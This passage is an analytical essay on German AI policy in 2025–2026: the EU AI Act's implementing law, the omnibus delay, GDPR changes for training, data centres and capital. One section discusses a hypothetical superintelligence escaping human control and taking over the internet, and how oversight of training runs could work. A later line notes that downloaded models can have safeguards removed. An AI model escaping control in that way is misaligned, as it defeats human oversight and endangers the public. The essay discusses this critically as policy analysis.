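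The coalition responded with amendments, explained in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The centre may now offer training and recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, and a joint committee of federal and state authorities will discuss actual cases. According to the report, neither the recommendations nor the discussions are binding, so the amendments do not remove eco's objection. Germany's constitution narrowly limits what a federal agency can order state authorities to do, and the coalition did not try to change that. In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag (2026) called a "one-stop shop" a goal to pursue further within the federal order, thereby conceding that the law does not create one. The agency must also publish a list of contacts, which the Bundestag committee suggested presenting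 as a chart of responsibilities.

The Greens and the Left worried instead about the independence of the chamber that oversees police, migration and the courts. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. The law forbids them to take instructions when they sit in the chamber, but they also run an agency whose AI work the digital ministry oversees. The Left abstained because it doubted that this arrangement satisfies the AI Act. The Greens voted against the bill and proposed a 21-point resolution calling for more staff, an independent advisory council, deadlines for handling complaints and a public register of AI in the federal administration. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the resolution.

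The CDU/CSU thought the bill pooled expertise and used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities and thought the bill did the opposite. Both descriptions fit the law, because a federal state that relies on its existing structures has to involve many of them.

The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by late January 2028, and again within three years. The SPD presented the early date as an improvement. The first evaluation will cover only about eight weeks of the law's most demanding part, the duties for hiring software and similar systems, because these begin on 2 December 2027 under the EU's new timetable.

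### The AI omnibus and Merz's demand

That timetable comes from the AI omnibus, the EU's *Verordnung 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the legislators wanted to finish before the first high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

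The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act describes its requirements in general terms, and the standards are supposed to turn them into something an engineer can check. Without them, a start-up with ten employees would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" data quality means. Because of the delay, job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and until then can rely only on older rules such as those against discrimination. The Left wanted the government to oppose any postponement or weakening of the Act in Brussels.

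In April 2026, Chancellor Merz demanded that the EU exempt industrial AI from the AI Act. This went further than Jarzombek, who had said in November that he wanted a law that was less bureaucratic and easier to handle. Gunther Kegel of the electrical industry association ZVEI agreed with Merz, calling additional laws for industrial AI superfluous for now, the left-wing daily junge Welt reported. Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to redirect planned AI investments if the AI Act stayed as it was.

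Merz got part of what he wanted, because the omnibus moves machinery from the first to the second of the AI Act's two groups of regulated products. Manufacturers of products in the first group, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while for products in the second, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements come through the EU's rules for those products. The maker of an industrial robot will therefore mainly have to follow the EU's machinery regulation, which already covers the robot's safety.

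The robot maker will still face requirements for AI, because the omnibus obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to write them, so it is not yet clear how much lighter they will be. The Bundestag's committee expects the machinery authorities to need help with AI in any case, and has given them access to the coordination centre. Medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, which are also industrial products, stay in the first group.

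The change for machinery is easy to defend, since applying two sets of rules to one robot costs money without making it much safer. But it does little for the software start-ups that Jarzombek usually talks about. The omnibus gives companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software more time to comply, but they will still have to meet largely the same requirements.

### Has the law held companies back?

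The minister, Wildberger (2026), gave the government's best-known example to the Bundestag on 20 March in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*. He described a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. Her first customer was in the United States because, he said, the legal framework there was faster and implementation easier.

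The story is weak evidence about the AI Act's effects. When Wildberger told it, no high-risk duty had taken effect anywhere in the EU. Software that makes production more efficient would not normally be high-risk either, unless it also controls something people's safety depends on. Other laws or their own purchasing departments may have slowed her German customers down. They may also have feared future duties, since a manufacturer that buys software for ten years cares about the rules that will apply in the third year.

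The same timing problem affects Jarzombek's complaint in September 2026 that the law had not brought developers to Europe. He was right that they had not arrived in large numbers. But the part of the law that he and others consider most burdensome had not yet taken effect, so it could have influenced developers only because they expected it to. Busch's threat shows that such expectations matter to companies, though a chief executive who wants a law changed has a strong reason to overstate their importance.

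However, junge Welt reported on a survey, presented by Cisco in spring 2026, in which 65 percent of industrial companies in Germany already used AI in production, compared with 61 percent in the EU and 56 percent worldwide. Cisco has a commercial interest in reporting strong demand because it sells network equipment to such companies, and using AI is easier than developing it. Still, if European regulation were scaring industry away from AI, one would not expect Germany to be ahead of the world average.

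The evidence supports the narrower complaint that companies did not know which authority would supervise them, what the standards would require or when the duties would start. The EU caused much of this uncertainty, but the German government contributed by naming its authorities a year late. The omnibus added to it, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 found that they had spent the money early.

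### Data protection and AI training

Jarzombek has criticised data protection since his time in opposition, when he cited the GDPR's failure to produce the promised European champions as a warning against the AI Act. He was right that the promise was not kept, but the GDPR does not explain Europe's weakness, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before it took effect in 2018, and they also have to obey it in Europe. In the committee in November 2025 he spoke about loosening the AI Act and did not mention the GDPR. The detailed proposals have come from the government and the Commission.

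The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and it forbids processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. This is difficult for AI developers because language models learn from billions of web pages, many of which mention somebody's illness or party membership. Developers cannot ask all these people for consent and cannot reliably find every such passage.

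Germany sent the Commission proposals for simplifying the GDPR before the Commission published its own, according to a position paper from the Frankfurt School (2026). On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two changes to the GDPR for AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest", an existing legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that ends up in the development or operation of an AI system. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in the system's answers.

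These changes are in a separate proposal from the AI omnibus, so they did not become law with it. Start-ups have more time to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the omnibus did not give them the new basis for training data.

The replies from Germany were less hostile than the political debate might suggest. The German Bar Association (DAV) welcomed the attempt to settle the question in principle and asked for changes in the details. The federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) commissioned a legal opinion, *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, which drafts a new Article 6a for the GDPR as an alternative. So the consumer side has also proposed a special rule for AI, and the dispute is largely about its conditions. Tobias Keber, who chairs the conference of German data protection authorities in 2026, took a similar line in heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful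 actors*. He wants the authorities to contribute constructively to the reforms and make the digital laws fit together better, while keeping the European standard of protection.

How these laws fit together was also an issue for the implementing law. In its statement for the March hearing, the federal data protection commissioner's office, BfDI (2026), focused on how AI supervision relates to data protection supervision, since AI systems depend on data. The final law requires AI supervisors to involve the data protection authorities when a case concerns data protection. In the Federal Network Agency's sandbox, the data protection authority itself judges whether a company may reuse personal data. The Greens wanted to go further, with binding guidelines from the data protection authorities and a ban on training AI with personal data that the state has collected under its official powers, but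 the coalition accepted neither.

The German government can change some rules without waiting for the EU. Slides by the law professor Paal (2026) summarise a reform package that the federal government adopted on 2 July 2026. The package is meant to remove German rules that are stricter than EU law requires, use the freedom that the GDPR leaves to member states, and simplify and combine the supervisory authorities. Changing the authorities would probably help small companies most. Germany has a data protection authority in every state as well as a federal one, and a start-up with customers in several states can get different answers to the same question about its training data.

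## Computing power, capital and the warnings about superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were warning that the technology could get out of control. Jarzombek responded in two radio interviews, explaining on WDR 5 why Europe had so little influence on the matter and on rbb24 Inforadio why he did not expect a European law to prevent the worst case.

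### The WDR interview

The news agency dpa summarised the first interview on 15 September in *Staatssekretär*, published by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Jarzombek said the United States and China were obviously the players, and Europe was now "something between moderator and playing field" because it had no comparably powerful models. He repeated his complaint that the AI Act's complicated rules had not attracted developers, but he also blamed large companies for investing too little in European data centres. He said Europe needed them for its sovereignty, meaning its ability to build and run AI without depending on others.

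The EU supports AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI models. Jarzombek thought they would help but not be enough, because anything the state does is complicated and slow. He wanted industry to place orders so that Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, the owner of Lidl, would build the data centres Europe needs.

His reasoning is that orders lead to data centres, data centres lead to models, and models lead to influence. He stated the first and last steps outright but only implied the second, which is the weakest.

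The AI Act plays almost no part in this argument, because it regulates AI systems and models, and a company can build a data centre without meeting any of its duties. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 affects data centres, for example by requiring new ones to reuse some of their waste heat. Electricity prices matter more, and German industry pays far more for electricity than American industry does. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its operator almost €9 million a year.

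### Would orders produce data centres?

Customer orders help finance data centres. The operator has to buy the chips before earning anything from them, and the chips lose much of their value within a few years. A customer who signs a five-year contract takes on part of that risk, and banks lend against such contracts. American data centre companies have grown this way, but their largest customers are AI developers and cloud companies that need enormous capacity. A German machine builder needs far less, mostly to run finished models and simulations.

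A company that orders from Telekom rather than Amazon may also pay more or get fewer services. It bears these disadvantages alone, while all of Europe benefits from greater independence. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even when a state secretary appeals to it to act. A government can change this by ordering computing power itself or by paying part of the price difference.

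In 2023, while in opposition, Jarzombek wanted federal orders for AI companies and state-supported computing power for start-ups. In 2026, as a member of the government, he called on industry to place orders, which is compatible with his earlier demand but costs his ministry nothing.

The companies he named had already begun to build. Telekom announced an AI data centre in Munich with the American chip maker Nvidia in November 2025, and expected it to increase Germany's AI computing power by about half. The Schwarz Group announced a much larger one in Lübbenau, south of Berlin, the same month. It has since announced another near Rostock, also worth billions, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The operators' and the EU's own plans compare with American projects as follows:

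| Project | Announced size |
|---|---|
| Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | About €1 billion, up to 10,000 AI chips |
| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau | €11 billion, room for up to 100,000 AI chips |
| One EU gigafactory, as first planned | About 100,000 AI chips |
| xAI, Memphis, first stage in 2024 | 100,000 AI chips |
| Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google | Up to one million AI chips |

The chips differ in performance, so the numbers allow only a rough comparison, but they still support Jarzombek's complaint about the gap. In spring 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded, and China about 15 percent. The EU and the rest of the world together had the remaining 10 percent or so.

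The Schwarz Group is a partial exception to his criticism of industry. It can pay for data centres out of its retail profits, and its supermarkets need cloud services, so it is its own first customer. Few German companies have both advantages.

### The gigafactories

Jarzombek's remark about slowness is fair. The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with €20 billion to support four or five. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that by September 2026 the EU had launched a programme for seven. Elon Musk's xAI says it set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. The EU took longer than that to get from the announcement to a call for bids.

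Part of the difference is that xAI had to convince only its own investors, while the EU must choose between competing sites, agree on shares with member states and private investors, and make sure the subsidy does not replace money that companies would have spent anyway. xAI also saved time in ways that a public programme could hardly copy. Environmental groups accused it, for example, of running gas turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits.

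If all seven gigafactories reached the size first planned, they would have about 700,000 chips in total. That would be a large addition for Europe, but it is fewer than Anthropic alone may use under its agreement with Google. The American companies will also have built more capacity by the time the gigafactories open.

Germany's own target has the same problem. At the government's digital summit in November 2026, Wildberger aimed to quadruple AI computing power by 2030, according to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026), an article written with the help of AI. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, performance would grow roughly fortyfold in four years. This is a rough comparison between a country's total and the largest single machines. If the target refers to electrical capacity, better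 chips would also more than quadruple computing power. But fourfold growth could easily leave Germany with a smaller share of the world's computing power than it has now.

### Would data centres produce models?

How much computing power developers need to train a large model depends on how well they use it. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips to train V3, which came close to the best American models of the time. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Telekom's Munich data centre, with 10,000 newer chips, could complete it in less than two weeks. This leaves out DeepSeek's many earlier experiments, and today's leading models require much more computing power. Even so, a lack of chips cannot be the only reason no German company produced such a model.

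Capital was also missing, as Aleph Alpha shows. The company gave up competing with the largest language models less than a year after announcing an investment of more than US$500 million. A developer of such models must pay for researchers and repeated training runs for years, while its competitors can spread the same costs over customers around the world. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, has more money and still competes. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

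Data centres would therefore help European developers only if somebody also paid for model development. Otherwise the customers Jarzombek wants to mobilise would probably use Telekom's and Schwarz's computers to run American or Chinese models. That would still have some value, because an operator under European law can keep a hospital's data in Europe and cannot receive an order from Washington to cut off its customers.

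The independence would be incomplete because nearly all the chips come from American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland. Germany was exempt, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, but a later American government could issue another one.

### Does influence require models?

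Jarzombek is right that the leading developers' home governments can influence them most directly. But Europe has influence too, because it controls an essential step in making every advanced AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for these chips, using mirrors and lenses from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in southern Germany. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, largely at American request. Using them to put pressure on the United States would be far riskier, because ASML also depends on American parts and Europe on American chips.

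Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests American models before their release, by agreement with the companies. It needs skilled staff and the companies' trust, but not a British language model. In 2023, the Scholz government had no plans for a similar institute.

### A superintelligence in the United States

On 17 September rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* carried a second interview, in which Jarzombek said there was no single, easy solution to the dangers of AI. He said that if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) in the United States took over the whole internet, "certainly no European law" could stop it. He added that Wildberger had strongly supported international monitoring and regulation.

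Taken literally, the statement is correct, but it would be just as true of an American law. Once a system has escaped all human control, fines and product bans have no effect on it, and neither international monitoring nor the European data centres that Jarzombek called for two days earlier would help. Laws and monitoring have to work before a company builds or releases such a system, so the useful question is how far European law applies at that stage.

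The EU AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU, and the most capable of these models fall under its duties for systemic risk. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists loss of control among the risks to examine. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, and it can require a developer to take a model off the European market.

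The gap arises when a company does not offer the model in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally. If an American laboratory trained a very powerful system, used it only to develop further AI and sold Europeans a weaker product, the European duties would apply to the product but hardly to the powerful system. The powerful system would be the more likely source of the disaster Jarzombek described.

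Even for products, the threat of exclusion from the EU market has limits. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because it considered European rules unpredictable. A company that expects a decisive lead from its next system might accept losing European sales for a while. This supports Jarzombek's argument that Europe cannot solve the problem alone. If he means that European law contributes little, his case is much weaker, because the notifications, tests and incident reports the law requires give public authorities information that an international agreement would also need.

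### What kind of international oversight?

The proposal for international oversight came from Wildberger, who told the Funke newspapers that international rules were necessary to keep AI under control, as Deutschlandfunk's *Wildberger fordert internationale Regeln für KI* (2026) reported on 15 September. Deutschlandfunk's report on the WDR interview, *Bundesregierung* (2026), said in its headline that the government took the warnings very seriously. Neither politician's reported remarks specify whether the rules should be binding, who would inspect the laboratories or what would happen to a country that refused.

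Training would be easier to monitor than most other software work. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers, and they use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and check the operators' records. They would find it harder to learn what a model can do or what a laboratory uses it for, and companies and governments would want to protect their secrets. An agreement would also need the United States and China, the two countries Jarzombek called the players.

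The case for European pressure is stronger than his remarks suggest. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so its managers have reason to continue even if they are worried. A binding rule for everyone would remove that reason. Amodei's call for a slower pace gave governments an unusual opening, because his own company would have to obey the rule. Europe would also give up less than the United States or China, since it has no leading laboratory to hold back. Jarzombek himself had said in 2025 that AI must not run completely uncontrolled.

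Because Europe has fallen behind, Americans may also suspect that it wants a pause in order to catch up. Wildberger says that Europe must catch up, so he would find it hard to dispel this suspicion. A proposal limited to safety tests and inspections would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, because Europe could apply it to its own gigafactories too.

Matthias Spielkamp objected to the whole discussion, arguing in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (2026) that the real loss of control begins when the media and politicians repeat the companies' warnings. As his title says, AI is not a natural event. People in companies decide to build it, and governments can hold them responsible. Jarzombek's picture of a superintelligence that no law can stop is open to this criticism because it shifts attention from companies' decisions, which laws can regulate, to a machine assumed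 to be uncontrollable.

### Capital since 2021

The Scholz government continued the Future Fund. The planned growth fund for insurers and pension schemes closed at €1 billion in November 2023, a small amount compared with the sums these institutions manage.

The same government also improved the tax rules for employee shares. Since 2024 employees no longer have to pay tax on these shares when they change jobs, provided the employer accepts liability for it. In December 2025 Merz's government launched the Deutschlandfonds, which is meant for energy networks and industry as well as start-ups. It combines about €30 billion of public money and guarantees and aims to bring total investment to about €130 billion.

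These programmes suit a company that needs €20 million to sell AI software to hospitals or factories, but not the developer of a leading language model. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round, more than the whole growth fund, which has to divide its money among dozens of funds and, through them, hundreds of companies. Europe would need a few very large investors to finance such a developer, and ASML's investment in Mistral shows that an industrial company can be one. Jarzombek asks industry for orders but does not mention investment, which European model developers may need more.

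In October 2026 Wildberger also called for a tax on revenue from AI, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). It would reach American companies that book their profits elsewhere. But start-ups often have revenue for years before they make a profit, so without an exemption for small companies the tax would fall on the businesses that the ministry wants to help.

### The state as a customer

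Jarzombek's most consistent demand since 2019 has been public contracts for start-ups. The 2025 coalition agreement took up the idea on a small scale. Federal offices would be allowed to place orders of up to €100,000 for innovative products from start-ups without a tender during a company's first four years. An order of that size can pay for a trial but not for a data centre, and the start-up still has to win a normal tender if the office wants to use its software across the administration.

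The state had a larger role at the digital summit in November 2026, which Jarzombek attended with Wildberger. *KI-Torschlusspanik* (Menhard, 2026) described public administration as an especially attractive market for AI. In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026), Menhard wrote that Wildberger mainly wanted to invest in AI for the public sector. Wildberger invited his audience to join "Team Ja" and assigned the sceptics to "Team Nein".

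Kai Dittmann of the civil rights organisation GFF said the summit left too little room for practical questions, such as how easily people can reach an authority online and whether it protects their privacy. Jutta Horstmann, speaking for an association of open-source companies, supported political leadership on AI but saw no positive vision of how the technology could serve society. Their criticism also matters for industrial policy, because an authority that only wants "more AI", without a specific task on which to test a small German supplier, will tend to choose the best-known product, which is usually American.

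### Autumn 2026

Wildberger was blunter about past mistakes than his state secretary. In a September interview, *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig* (Peters, 2026), he said he was shocked that Germany was only now recognising its dependence on American technology companies, and blamed decades of political failure. The CDU led the federal government for 16 of those years, from 2005 to 2021, and during part of that time Jarzombek was its group's digital spokesman and then start-up commissioner. By the end of November Wildberger thought Europe could still catch up in AI, according to *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026).

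On 3 December Jarzombek discussed the power of technology billionaires on the ZDF talk show "Maybrit Illner". He clashed with the Social Democrat Karl Lauterbach, a former health minister, over European AI regulation, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Sicherheitsexpertin warnt bei Illner vor der Macht der Tech-Konzerne*. In *Lauterbach*, a September interview with Gaugele, Lauterbach had warned that AI could very soon develop substances terrorists could use. European law can do more about this danger than about a runaway superintelligence. A company that offers a model in the EU has to test it for such abilities and build in safeguards. The law offers less protection once somebody can download the model and remove the safeguards.

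The two politicians agreed that the balance of power between states and technology companies was shifting massively. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, went further, saying it was not clear that states still had the upper hand, according to Express' *„Nicht eindeutig, dass die Staaten noch am längeren Hebel sitzen“*. If she is right, Europe has reason to want its own data centres, as Jarzombek does, but also to keep binding rules for the companies whose models will run in them.
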